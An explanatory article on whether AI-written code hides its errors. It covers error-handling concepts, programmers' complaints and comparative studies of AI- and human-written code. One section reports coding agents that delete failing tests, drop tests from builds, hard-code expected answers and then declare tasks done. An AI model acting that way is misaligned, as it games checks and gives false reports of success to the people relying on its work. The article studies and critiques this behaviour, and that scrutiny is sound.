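# Whether AI-written code hides its errors

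## How programs report errors and how code can hide them

Many programmers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code in their daily work. Some of them report that this code tends to hide its failures. When the program should stop with an error, it instead logs a warning, substitutes an invented value, or reports success, and then carries on, so whoever relies on the output sees nothing wrong. Whether models generally do this, whether they do it more than people do, and why are empirical questions, but "hiding an error" covers several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

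### Exceptions, return codes, exit codes and logs

A program consists of functions, which are named pieces of code that call one another. The function that makes a call is the caller, and it needs a result before it can continue. Sometimes the called function can't produce one because a file is missing, the network is down, or a user typed a word where a number belongs. It then has two common ways to report the failure to the caller.

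The older way to report an error is a return code, a special value that takes the place of the answer. In C, the function `malloc`, which reserves memory, returns `NULL` if it cannot get any. The caller has to check for `NULL` and act on it, but C does not force the check, and a program without it goes on with a bad value. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay on how the company's engineers plan for failure, includes C code that makes this check and ends the program if the memory is unavailable. It also says that developers often ignore such failures because they are so rare.

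Most newer languages also have exceptions. An exception signals that an operation failed, and it stops normal execution unless some code, called a handler, catches it. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, describes how this works in Python. The programmer puts the risky lines in a `try` block and follows it with one or more `except` blocks, each for a named type of exception. If a risky line fails, Python skips the rest of the `try` block and looks for an `except` block of the matching type. If there is one, it runs, and the program continues after the `except` blocks. If there is none, the exception passes to the caller, then to the caller's caller, and so on. Programmers call this propagation, and they also use the word when a function passes an error value to its caller. If no handler catches the exception, the program stops and prints a report of what failed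 and on which line.

If a programmer forgets to check a return code, the program keeps running after the error, but if they forget to handle an exception, it stops visibly.

When a program ends, it also returns a number, called its exit code, to whatever started it. According to GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash command shell, zero means success and any other number means failure, so different codes can indicate different failures (127, for instance, means the shell could not find the command). A scheduler that runs a job every night may check only this number. A Python program that stops because of an uncaught exception returns a non-zero code, but if a handler catches the exception and the program runs to its last line, the code is normally zero.

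Programs also report errors in logs, the running record that a program keeps of its own work. Sajip's *Logging HOWTO*, Python's guide to the subject, defines five levels of severity for log messages: debug, info, warning, error and critical. A warning means that something unexpected happened but that the software "is still working as expected". An error means that the software could not perform some function. The level often determines who sees the message. In one arrangement Sajip describes, all messages go to a file, those at error level or above also go to standard output, and only critical ones go out by email. Somebody would have to open the file to see a warning.

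### One failed lookup, six responses

Suppose a job adds up 1,000 invoices and gives the total in dollars. Of these, 980 are already in dollars. The other 20 are for 15,000 yen each, which is 100 dollars at 150 yen to the dollar, so together they are worth 2,000 dollars. The function `get_rate` looks up the value of one unit of a currency in dollars, which is 1.0 for the dollar and 1/150 for the yen. One night the service that supplies the yen rate does not respond, so `get_rate` raises an exception, `RateLookupError`, for every yen invoice.

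The plainest version of the job has no handler at all:

```python
def total_in_dollars(invoices):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
        total += invoice.amount * rate
    return total
```

Here the exception from the first yen invoice propagates and ends the function. Unless a caller handles it, the job stops with an error report, a non-zero exit code and no total. Nobody can pay or book a wrong amount, but the 980 good invoices don't get added up either.

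A more patient version sets the failures aside and hands them back together with the sum:

```python
def total_in_dollars(invoices):
    total, failed = 0, []
    for invoice in invoices:
        try:
            total += invoice.amount * get_rate(invoice.currency)
        except RateLookupError as error:
            failed.append((invoice.number, error))
    return total, failed
```

The total is 2,000 dollars too low, and the caller receives a list of exactly which 20 invoices are missing and why. (Python also has a stricter relative of this, the `ExceptionGroup`, with which a program can finish the loop and then raise all the collected errors at once.)

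Now let the handler write a warning and skip the invoice, and let the function return only the total:

```python
        except RateLookupError:
            logger.warning("No rate, skipping %s", invoice.number)
```

The sum is the same as before, 2,000 dollars too low, but the list has gone. Or the handler can fill the gap with a made-up rate:

```python
        try:
            rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
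        except RateLookupError:
            logger.warning("No rate, using 1.0")
            rate = 1.0
        total += invoice.amount * rate
```

Each invoice for 15,000 yen is now added to the total as 15,000 dollars. The 20 invoices add 300,000 dollars instead of 2,000, so the total is 298,000 dollars too high. The rate of 1.0 looks reasonable because it is correct for the other 980 invoices. Two small edits make things worse. The first deletes the warning. The second also changes the last line so that the function returns a status of "ok" with the total.

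| Response to the failed lookup | Total | What the caller can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Let the exception propagate | None | That the job failed, and why |
| Return a partial total and a list | 2,000 dollars too low | Which 20 invoices are missing |
| Warn and skip | 2,000 dollars too low | Nothing, unless someone reads the log |
| Warn and use 1.0 | 298,000 dollars too high | Nothing, unless someone reads the log |
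| Use 1.0 without a warning | 298,000 dollars too high | Nothing |
| Use 1.0 and return "ok" | 298,000 dollars too high | That all went well, which is false |

The last four responses all suppress the error by catching the exception without reporting the failure to the caller. Both versions that write to the log record the failure only as a warning and then carry on. By Sajip's definitions that is the wrong level, because the software was not working as expected. His guide recommends raising an exception to report an error, and logging at error level or above when a program has to suppress one, as a long-running server might.

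The invented rate is a fallback, a substitute value, data source or method that takes over after a failure. A fallback is silent if the program notifies neither the caller nor the user, even if it writes a line to a log that neither of them reads. Returning "ok" after an operation fails is false success, a return value or status that wrongly reports success. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI-written code for what it calls "failure truthfulness", gives a few-line example of a function that tries to save some data and returns "ok" whether or not the save works.

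All the handlers above name the one exception they expect. A broad handler, in Python usually `except Exception`, catches nearly every kind. If the programmer misspells `get_rate`, Python raises a different exception, `NameError`, which the narrow handler doesn't catch, so the job stops at the first invoice. A broad handler with a default of 1.0 catches the error on every lookup. All 1,000 invoices then get a rate of 1.0, and the total is again 298,000 dollars too high, even though the rate service is working. Python's tutorial advises catching specific types and letting unexpected ones propagate. Where a handler does catch everything, it advises printing or logging the exception and then raising it again.

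### When a program should stop and when it should go on

The argument that software should stop when it detects a fault is decades old. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed the failure statistics of a commercial fault-tolerant system and found that administration and software were the main causes. *Background on “fail fast”* (2024), a blog post on the term's history, traces it to that report, in which Gray says a software module should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". Gray's wider design relied on pairs of processes, in which the backup could take over only if its partner had visibly failed.

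In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) argued that everyday programs should fail fast, which he and most programmers now take to mean stopping visibly as soon as an assumption is broken. His example is a web system that reads its maximum number of connections from a settings file. A developer mistypes the name of the setting during a minor upgrade. If the code returns a default of 10 when the setting is missing, everything looks fine until customers run into slowdowns, and finding the cause may take days. If the code instead raises an exception that names the setting and the file, the developer sees the problem at once and can fix it in about 30 seconds. Failing fast makes the symptom appear close to the cause, but it does not reduce the number of mistakes, at least at first.

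A second argument for reporting an error is that the caller is often better placed to decide what to do about it. *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives the example of a function that copies a file. The function should not keep retrying for an hour before giving up, because whoever writes the calling program knows much more about what the failure means, such as whether another file server would do just as well. In the invoice example, whoever wrote `get_rate` cannot know whether yesterday's rate would be acceptable, but someone in the finance department could say immediately. Amazon adds that fallback code is hard to test and runs so rarely that its bugs can go unnoticed for years. For these reasons, its engineers almost never use fallbacks, and prefer to make the main path more reliable or let the caller handle the error.

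Not every failure should stop the whole program. Shore writes that a crash is never appropriate once customers are using the software. In his example of a batch job, the program catches the exception from a failed item, logs it, pages the system administrator and goes on to the next item. He objects to catch-all handlers scattered through the rest of the code, because they keep exceptions from reaching the one place that sends the alert.

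Web pages are the clearest case for continuing after an error. React's *Error Boundaries*, a documentation page for a widely used web interface library, describes a component that catches a failure in one part of the screen and shows a message in its place. Facebook Messenger wraps its sidebar, conversation log and message box separately, so one can fail while the others keep working. However, if no such component catches the failure, React removes the whole interface, on the reasoning that a payments app does less harm by showing nothing than by showing a wrong amount.

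Engineers call this graceful degradation, meaning a deliberate, disclosed reduction in service after a failure. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, which AWS wrote for Amazon's cloud customers, gives the example of a shop whose landing page loses its personalised recommendations but still shows everything else. Another example is a batch of database writes that continues past a failed item and reports to the caller which items failed and why, like the invoice job with its list of 20. But for payments, AWS suggests that consistency may matter more than staying available.

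Graceful degradation differs from suppression in that whoever relies on the result can tell that something failed. Whether the program continues or stops does not settle which one it is, and neither does the size of the error. A total that skips some invoices is the same number with or without a list of them, but only the list shows that something went wrong. AWS accepts a component serving slightly stale or alternate data when a dependency fails. A shopper who gets last week's bestsellers instead of personal recommendations will probably never know, so this is strictly a silent fallback, but it is close to harmless if the people who run the shop can see that the recommendation service is down. Whether a fallback does harm therefore has to be judged separately from whether it discloses the failure.

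### What the claim contains

"AI-written code hides its errors" can mean at least five things. One is that models omit error handling, which a reviewer can test by listing the operations that can fail and looking for missing checks. But in Python, code with no handler lets the exception propagate, as the first version of the invoice job does, so a study that finds models leave out exception handlers has found nearly the opposite of hiding errors. In C, however, a missing check on a return code can hide a failure completely.

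Another claim is that models suppress errors. Checking it means examining what existing handlers do, and an automatic scan can search thousands of files for handlers that neither raise the exception again nor return an error. The scan cannot determine whether the code was meant to continue after an error, and Parris grants that some of the code his own scanner flags continues on purpose. The claim that models downgrade errors to warnings requires even closer inspection. A count of warnings proves little, because a handler may log a warning and then raise the exception again. Better evidence is what the code does after logging the warning, or an edit in which a model replaced a raised exception with a warning.

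Silent fallback is harder to confirm by reading the code, because a rate of 1.0 is correct in some programs and badly wrong in others. Someone has to know what the output should be. The clearest test is to break the lookup deliberately, run the job and compare its output with the true total. This also shows whether the program reports "ok" after the lookup fails.

The last claim is that models do these things more than humans do. Examples of bad AI-written code can't show this alone, because people wrote code like this long before language models existed. In 2004 Shore was already telling readers to search their programs for catch-all handlers and remove them. Testing the claim requires comparing AI-written code with human code of a similar kind, size and language, but who wrote what can be hard to determine. Much of the newer material comes from coding agents, which are language models that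 edit files, run commands and tests, and work through several steps. A change that an agent submits for review is called an agentic pull request. Datasets label such code as AI-written, but a person may have rewritten half of it first, so "AI-attributed code" is the safer term. Mislabelled files will usually make a real difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

AI-written code hides errors systematically only if models add harmful error handlers more often than they leave out needed ones. Equal rates would suggest poor error handling in general rather than a bias towards concealment. The bias must also be larger than that of human programmers on comparable work. It must appear in models from different developers, in programming languages with different conventions for handling errors, and across different tasks, including tasks where nobody asked for code that never crashes.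 A model that swallows exceptions only when the user has demanded a program that must not stop is following a bad instruction.

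## What programmers report about AI-written error handling

The claim that AI-written code hides its errors spread mainly through programmers' posts about their own work. The best-known post is by Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. On 9 October 2025, Karpathy (2025) wrote on the social network X that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case", and blamed how AI companies train them. He added that exceptions are a normal part of developing software. Nearly 7,000 people liked the post.

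Karpathy followed it with a picture of a Python function that divides one number by another. The function first checks whether the first number is very large or the second is close to zero. In either case, it logs a warning and returns infinity or "not a number" instead of dividing. Some readers criticised this as real model output. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, Karpathy then explained that the code was "just a joke illustrating the point" and linked to the ChatGPT conversation that produced it. By then, two commenters had attributed it to Claude, and one of them had written that GPT does not do this. The function is therefore not evidence of how models normally write, and people's impressions of which model has the habit may be unreliable too.

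Karpathy gave a real example later that month, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why coding models had been so little help with nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple ChatGPT clone. Karpathy answered that the models were "way too over-defensive" and that they added "all these try-catch statements" (many languages use `catch` where Python has `except`). He said they kept trying to turn his code into a production system, although he was happy with the assumptions it relied on. He was complaining about clutter and didn't say that any of the handlers hid a failure. He also described nanochat as unusual code and said that agents do well on routine work. Slashdot quotes him as saying that he had tried agents on the project only "a few times".

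### The code in the complaints

*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a function that fetches a number from a database and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. Like the invented exchange rate in the invoice job, the 0 looks like real data, which could be disastrous if the number is a price in a shop. A misspelt table name would make the function return 0 every time, and testers might not notice. The example mixes the syntax of two programming languages and would not run, so the author evidently wrote it by hand to show the pattern.

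The same post lists some habits that involve no exception handler, such as supplying a default for a dictionary entry that should always exist. In Python, `config["price"]` raises an exception if the entry is missing, while `config.get("price", 0)` returns 0 without an error. A commenter on frontpage who writes data-processing scripts also complains that model-written code looks up a required setting with `get`, checks whether it got anything, prints a message and returns `False`. He would rather use square brackets and let the script stop. Shore warned about a nearly identical case, a mistyped setting, in 2004. Because these habits involve no handler, a scan for bad `except` blocks will miss them.

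Sean Goedecke's *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* describes a bigger version of the habit, in which the agent writes a whole second method to use if the first fails. He has seen it in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, from three different companies. His main example is a program that groups the pages of a wiki by topic. A sensible way to do this is the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. An agent will usually write that and then add a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, so the user sees groups whether or not the Louvain method worked.

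If the Louvain method scores 90 out of 100 but a bug crashes its code on half of the test wikis, and the program falls back to alphabetical grouping, which scores 30, the benchmark average is 60. The programmer then concludes that the method is mediocre, when it is good but its code has a bug. Goedecke considers this worst in prototypes, because people who are trying out an idea rarely read the code line by line. In changes to an existing product, he finds fallbacks annoying but easy to delete before review. His other examples are a canned reply when a request to an AI model fails, placeholder data when a service returns only part of what the program needs, and a keyword check when a more sophisticated spam detector fails.

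The Daily WTF, a site that collects bad code, published a stranger specimen. A reader's colleague, who used a language model without reading its output, produced Python code that checks records for missing fields. In shortened form, it does this:

```python
if record.title is None:
    logger.error("No title in %s", record.key)
    try:
        raise ValueError("Title missing")
    except ValueError:
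        pass
```

The code logs the problem at the right level. But the exception never leaves the block that raised it, so the last four lines have no effect and the program continues with an incomplete record. The site guesses that the developer had told the model to raise an error if a field was missing. If so, the model followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose. A study that counted `raise` statements as good error handling would rate this code well. None of the code reached the product, and the employer fired the colleague after a few weeks.

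Even an error handler that hides nothing makes more work for reviewers. If a model writes it before the program has ever run, the handler is a guess about which errors will occur and where. A reviewer has to work out which guesses guard against real errors and what the user would see in each case. One commenter on frontpage dislikes such code because it fills up with paths that nobody has ever run, which makes it harder to review and leaves room for odd behaviour.

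### Failures in more than 15 applications

The closest thing to a systematic collection of failures comes from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Its researchers built more than 15 applications by "vibe coding", which means describing what they wanted to an AI tool without reading the code. They used five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) and tested up to November 2025. They tried the important features, recorded every failure, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns.

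The ninth pattern is exception and error handling. One of the researchers' three main findings is that agents write just enough error handling for the application to run from end to end without crashing. Their example is a journal application with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. When the request fails, the code catches the error and logs it in the browser's developer console, which ordinary users never open, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…".

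A worse case appears under the fifth pattern, which covers failed calls to outside services. In that version of the journal, the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so every request failed and the user got a stock sentence about having had a good day. A user who sees "Generating…" for five minutes will suspect that something is broken, but has no reason to suspect it after getting a cheerful, plausible summary. This case is a silent fallback in the terms used here, but DAPLab files it under outside services, so even a count of the ninth pattern would leave it out.

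DAPLab does not say how many of the hundreds of failures belong to each pattern, and its table only shows which patterns appeared in which tool. The researchers also did not have people build the same applications by hand for comparison. Two of the five tools, Claude and Cline, ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers searched deliberately and recorded all the failures they found, whereas a blogger picks the one that annoyed him. They also found the same canned reply to a failed AI request that Goedecke describes. Two observers with different projects are unlikely to have found it by chance, so agents probably write it often.

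### Agents that report success

A coding agent can also hide failures in its own work, however its code handles exceptions. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Jason Gorman (2026) responds to the many people who say they let agents write complex software for hours or days without stepping in. He suspects that some of them are lying, but says others believe it because the agent failed without telling them. He lists familiar ways agents hide failures: deleting failing tests, dropping tests from the build, and hard-coding the expected answer so that a test passes. The agent then declares the task done, and later tasks build on the broken result.

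Gorman's main evidence is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and reruns its tests. If the tests still pass after a change that should break something, they don't check that part of the program. Gorman writes that the results usually show a high chance that the code is broken without its owners knowing. He also cites a web browser and a C compiler that he says came out of long experiments by the teams behind Cursor and Claude Code and did not work.

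Gorman has a good point about the evidence. An agent that wrongly reports success keeps running, while one that stops to report a problem ends its unattended run, so a long run is weak evidence of good work. But the post gives no figures, and Gorman, who sells training in software development, goes far beyond his examples in doubting that this technology will ever work reliably on its own. His "silent failing" is a form of false success in which the agent, rather than a function, makes the false report. It differs from suppression, because an agent might write code that propagates every exception and still claim to have finished a task that it hasn't.

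### Programmers who disagree

Several people on frontpage suspected that the prompt was the cause, since a model asked for a division function that handles every possible case will write one. That would explain the joke function, but not why people who ask for the opposite also get such code. One commenter had a standing rule against catch-all handlers and found that Claude did not always follow it.

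Others supported the defensive style. One argued that such checks are necessary in safety-critical software when the caller can't be relied on to catch an exception. Another said that a program recovering files from a failing hard drive should not stop at the first bad file. The best reply was that only the loop over the files needs to catch the exception, as in Shore's batch job. In that commenter's experience, models write code that avoids raising exceptions at all and turns the failed files into warnings.

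Programmers agree less about which models do it. The commenter with the standing rule said he had never had the problem with GPT-5, while Goedecke names Codex, OpenAI's own agent, as an offender. Under Karpathy's post, one user had seen it in all the recent major models, including invented values that ensure a function can never fail. Another was delighted with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after what he called a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions. But DAPLab ran that model in two of its five tools, and the researchers still complained about suppressed errors. These people may all be right about their own projects, since they used different languages, prompts and tools.

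It is also unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a January 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, in which Jamie Twiss argued that assistants were moving from obvious crashes towards code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. He based this partly on a small test with several versions of ChatGPT. Karpathy, by contrast, had clearly come to find agents far more useful. According to Fortune (2026), he told a podcast in March 2026 that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, having previously written about 80 per cent of it himself. Willison (2026) quotes him in April crediting OpenAI's best coding model with restructuring an entire code base in an hour. But neither remark is about exceptions, and a better agent could still write too many handlers. Most of the reports with a date describe models from 2025, so they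 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Some programmers used to praise models for this. In July 2024 Paf (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, wrote in *Making information more accessible* that the leading models were "quite good about including error handling in code", especially on request. Paf and Karpathy may have noticed the same habit and judged it differently. A programmer who worries about missing checks will welcome a handler around every risky line until one of them hides an important error.

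### How often, and compared with whom

These reports leave little doubt that models write code of this kind, in several forms and through tools from several companies. They don't give a rate, because nobody counted the handlers that were fine. The missing rate matters more than usual because agents write so much code. If an agent writes 2,000 handlers in a month and 40 of them hide an error, while a colleague writes 100 and 3 do, the agent's rate is 2 per cent and the colleague's is 3 per cent. But their team will have run into far more bad handlers from the agent, and will understandably blame it.

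These posts are also a biased sample. People rarely post about an exception that propagated as it should, and The Daily WTF exists to publish the worst code its readers can find. Many of the commenters were replying to Karpathy, so their agreement is not independent of his complaint. There is also a bias in the other direction, because programmers can't complain about hidden errors that nobody has found.

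Several commenters in the discussion on frontpage pointed out that people do this too. One said that "expert beginners" program this way and are so productive that they have written a good deal of existing code. Another thought that Karpathy's parody looked much like mature commercial software, with its handlers for one edge case after another. A third recalled that Verity Stob, a columnist for programmers, described colleagues who keep a failed program running as "nailing the corpse in an upright position".

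## Error handling in AI-written and human-written repositories

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions that people had published on GitHub with versions that language models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The human-written functions give a rough baseline for how often people hide errors. The researchers checked them with static analysers, which flag suspicious patterns in code without running it. PMD, their analyser for Java, has one rule against broad exception handlers and another against empty ones, which catch an exception and do nothing.

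An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), reports that PMD found 9,749 broad handlers in 221,795 human-written Java functions, or 4.4 per 100 functions. They were the fifth most common fault in that code. Empty handlers weren't in the top five, so people must have written fewer of them.

The fifth most common fault in human Python code is a different one, in which a handler catches one exception and raises another without linking it to the first. It occurs 10,108 times, or 3.5 times per 100 functions. The missing link makes the cause harder to trace, but the caller still receives an exception. A separate security scan flagged 13,157 places where human Python code did not properly check for unusual conditions, and the researchers took this to confirm that people often leave out exception handling. In Python, leaving it out mostly means that the exception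 propagates.

These figures measure risky habits rather than hidden errors. A broad handler may re-raise the exception, as Python's tutorial advises. A narrow handler that logs a message and continues hides the failure from the caller but breaks neither of PMD's rules. The Python and Java functions came from popular repositories and had written descriptions, so they are probably tidier than most human-written code.

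### The same functions written by models

For each human function, the researchers gave a model the function's name, inputs and description and asked for the code. They used DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages, GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

Broad handlers are not among the five most common Java faults for any of the models. The fifth most common fault occurred about 7,000 times for GPT-3.5, 9,000 times for DeepSeek-Coder and 6,000 times for Qwen, so each model must have written fewer broad handlers than people did. These lower totals don't refute the programmers' complaints, because the models' functions were also only about half as long. People wrote 3.1 broad handlers per 1,000 lines of Java, and GPT-3.5 could have written up to 3.5 without the fault reaching its top five. The published counts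 therefore can't show whether people or models write broad handlers at a higher rate.

DeepSeek-Coder has a related fault in its top five. In Java, it often prints an exception's stack trace, which is the report of what failed and on which line. Applied to the invoice job, the usual form looks like this:

```java
try {
    total += invoice.amount * getRate(invoice.currency);
} catch (Exception e) {
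    e.printStackTrace();
}
```

Suppose a program is adding up invoices and one lookup fails. If the error handler only prints a stack trace and moves on to the next invoice, the total could come out 2,000 dollars too low without the caller finding out. DeepSeek-Coder's code contained about 14,000 lines that print stack traces, or 6.3 per 100 functions. The rate in human-written code was below 4.4 per 100 functions, since this fault isn't among its five most common. The gap per line of code is wider because the human-written functions were longer. Improta and colleagues treat these lines as leftover debugging code. Some of the handlers may raise the exception again after printing the trace, but any that don't are suppressing the error.

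In C, the same model failed to check return codes 17,010 times, or 6.1 times per 100 functions. People, Qwen and gpt-oss each had at most 7,583 faults in the whole category of checking and error handling, so their rate of unchecked return codes was at most 2.7 per 100. Since an unchecked return code can hide a failure, this is the study's clearest case of a model hiding errors more than people do, but it involves only one of the three models.

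The researchers suggest that the models' functions were shorter partly because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They inferred this from the functions' size and didn't count the missing handlers. If they are right, these models did nearly the opposite of what Karpathy complained about in 2025. The task may be part of the reason, because a model that fills in one function from a sentence or two has no wider program to keep running.

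The researchers also gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks from a set on which at least two of the older models had done badly. Its functions were about as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C, so the difference in length that was the evidence for missing error handling had mostly disappeared. The analysers found 933 faults in its code and 947 in the human code, but the paper doesn't break these down finely enough to compare error handlers.

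*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, on 4,442 Java tasks. All three researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, the analyser they used, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults. They had no human code for comparison.

One of their most frequent findings was that models raise generic exceptions. A model writes `throw new Exception()` where it should define a specific type, such as `RateLookupError`. The generic exception is imprecise but not silent, because it stops normal execution like any other. But it can cause trouble later, because a caller can only catch it with a broad handler.

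The study's category for exception-handling bugs is closer to the complaint that AI-written code hides its errors, because it covers swallowing exceptions and failing to pass them on. Between 12 and 17 per cent of each model's bugs fell into it, but bugs were a small part of what SonarQube found, so this comes to only one or two cases per 100 tasks. Only four of SonarQube's roughly 550 rules feed the category, so the true number of handlers that hide errors could be much higher. The share was about 17 per cent for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, although the newer model passed 77 per cent of its tests and the older one 72 per cent.

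### Files from agentic pull requests

AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) is the study that comes closest to testing the claim. In it, Parris defines failure truthfulness as the property that a system's outputs "accurately represent its internal success or failure state". A program can lack this property even if it gives the right answer whenever nothing fails, like the version of the invoice job that returns "ok". Ordinary correctness tests don't distinguish such a program from one that reports its failures accurately.

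AIRA has 15 checks. A scanner runs 13 of them by applying fixed rules to the code, and a human reviewer has to do the other two. Several match the forms of hidden error described earlier. Separate checks look for success reported after a failure, swallowed exceptions, fallbacks, and ambiguous returns, such as returning `None` both when a customer has no discount and when the discount lookup failed. Other checks are less closely related to hidden errors, such as those for safeguards that a program relaxes outside live use and for retries that might write the same data twice.

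The scanner rates each finding as high, medium or low severity, where high means clear concealment of a failure. The rating nearly always depends on which check produced the finding. When Parris scanned six systems that companies had built with AI tools, every false success was rated high, every ambiguous return medium and every fallback low. High-severity counts therefore leave out silent fallbacks, which were Goedecke's main complaint, and include some faults that have little to do with hidden errors.

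The scan of those six systems produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, and 1,239 of the findings were swallowed exceptions. It can't show that AI tools are worse than people, because it included no human-written code for comparison. Parris also first noticed the problem in these systems, and he treats the scan as a description of where the idea came from.

To compare code from many projects, he took the AI code from AIDev, a dataset of agentic pull requests on GitHub. His pilot used 300 AI-attributed files from accepted pull requests, with 100 each in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The 300 human files came from repositories last changed before January 2022, which makes help from a language model unlikely.

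In the pilot, AI-attributed files had 1.32 times as many high-severity findings per file as human files, with nearly all of the difference coming from JavaScript. The two groups were level in Python. In TypeScript, the human files had twice as many findings per file, but one outlier accounted for 22 of their 32 findings, and without it the human rate fell from 0.32 to 0.10. The human TypeScript files also came from only six repositories. To see how much this mattered, Parris repeatedly drew six AI-side repositories at random. Their average matched or exceeded the human rate without the outlier 51 per cent of the time, so the pilot was inconclusive about TypeScript.

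He then ran a larger comparison with a better set of human files. AIDev had no usable human files, so he collected some from other pull requests on GitHub and removed any with signs of AI use, which left 1,636. He matched these to the AI-attributed files by language and size, with at most four files from any one repository, which left 955 on each side. The AI-attributed files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, a ratio of 1.80.

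| High-severity findings per file | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Larger study, AI | Larger study, human | Ratio in larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All files | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

Parris credits the better human sample with clearing up the confusion over TypeScript. But the human sample can't explain the change in Python, where the human rate barely moved and the AI rate nearly tripled. Both AI samples came from AIDev, and if the rate can nearly triple between them, a ratio of 2.27 is much less exact than it looks.

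The counts for individual checks are steadier. They appear to be counts of files that failed a check, however many findings each file had. (The AI side of the larger study has 65 low-severity findings, presumably all fallbacks, but only 33 fallback failures.)

| Files that failed the check | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Larger study, AI | Larger study, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 61 | 43 | 263 | 185 |
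| Fallbacks | 14 | 12 | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous returns | 7 | 9 | 30 | 32 |
| Degraded output shown as normal | 11 | 7 | 43 | 45 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 15 | 28 | 80 | 96 |
| Safeguards relaxed outside live use | 6 | 8 | 23 | 13 |

The ratio for swallowed exceptions was 1.42 in both the pilot and the larger study, although the overall ratio rose from 1.32 to 1.80. In the larger study, the scanner flagged 28 per cent of AI-attributed files and 19 per cent of human files for swallowing exceptions.

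Human-written files did worse than AI-written ones on background tasks in both comparisons. This check flags tasks that a program starts but doesn't supervise, so nobody may notice if they fail. The tables have no row for false success, so they don't show whether agents write functions that wrongly return "ok" more often than people do.

Swallowed exceptions may not account for all of the 1.80 ratio. The AI-written repositories have 184 more high-severity findings than the human-written ones, but only 78 more files that failed the exception check and 10 more that failed the check on relaxed safeguards. The rest must come from files with several findings each or from checks missing from the table. One of the missing checks is for whether tests cover failures as well as successes. If that check contributes much, part of the ratio reflects missing tests rather than how the code handles exceptions.

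### How much weight the ratio can bear

The paper gives no confidence interval, the range of values that chance alone could plausibly explain. If the findings were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of 1.80 would run from about 1.5 to 2.1. But findings cluster, because a programmer or agent who swallows one exception in a file will often swallow ten. The interval would reach 1, meaning no difference, if clustering multiplied the variance of the counts by about 13. In the pilot's human-written TypeScript files, a single file with 22 findings had a slightly larger effect than that by itself. The pilot sample was much smaller and its outlier was extreme, so clustering probably has less effect in the larger study, but the published tables don't contain enough information to check.

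Counting failed files partly avoids this problem, because a file with 22 findings counts only once. On the same simple assumption, the gap between 28 and 19 per cent has an interval of about 4 to 12 percentage points. Clustering by repository would widen that interval. The human files came from 279 repositories, but the 955 AI-attributed files came from only 135, about seven each, so the limit of four files per repository can't have applied to the AI side. Files from one project tend to share its conventions, and an agent may copy the error handling it finds there. Still, clustering would have to be strong to eliminate the gap, so the difference in swallowed exceptions is better supported than the 1.80 figure.

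A bigger worry is that Parris wrote the scanner himself and reports no manual check of how many of its findings were real. He says only that people should review findings before acting on them. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms from their own analysers cancel out when the same tool scans both groups, but not if the groups' coding styles trigger false alarms at different rates. They also inspected a random sample of findings and saw no systematic false alarms, although they didn't estimate an error rate.

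That exception matters for AIRA because Parris designed its checks after watching AI tools write code for the six systems, and he chose faults that his theory about training rewards predicts. The scanner may therefore detect suppression more easily in the forms common in AI-written code than in those common in human-written code. To settle this, someone would have to read a few hundred files from each group without knowing who wrote them, and record the scanner's false alarms and the hidden errors it missed. Parris has published the scanner, so others could do this.

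It is also unclear who wrote the code. An agentic pull request may change a few lines in a file that people wrote over several years. On the human side, a filter for signs of AI use won't catch a programmer who pasted in a chatbot's answer without mentioning it. Mislabeling like this would make the gap between the two groups look too small.

The choice of projects could bias the result in either direction. Parris matched files by language and size but not by what the software does. A web server has good reason to catch an exception from one request and keep serving other users, while a calculation library usually has none. If people use agents more for web applications, AI-attributed files will contain more handlers that keep a program running, even if agents and people write the same code for the same job. Parris lists this as a limitation and wants the next study to separate types of system.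 Comparing AI and human files from the same repository would help even more, because the files would share a purpose and conventions.

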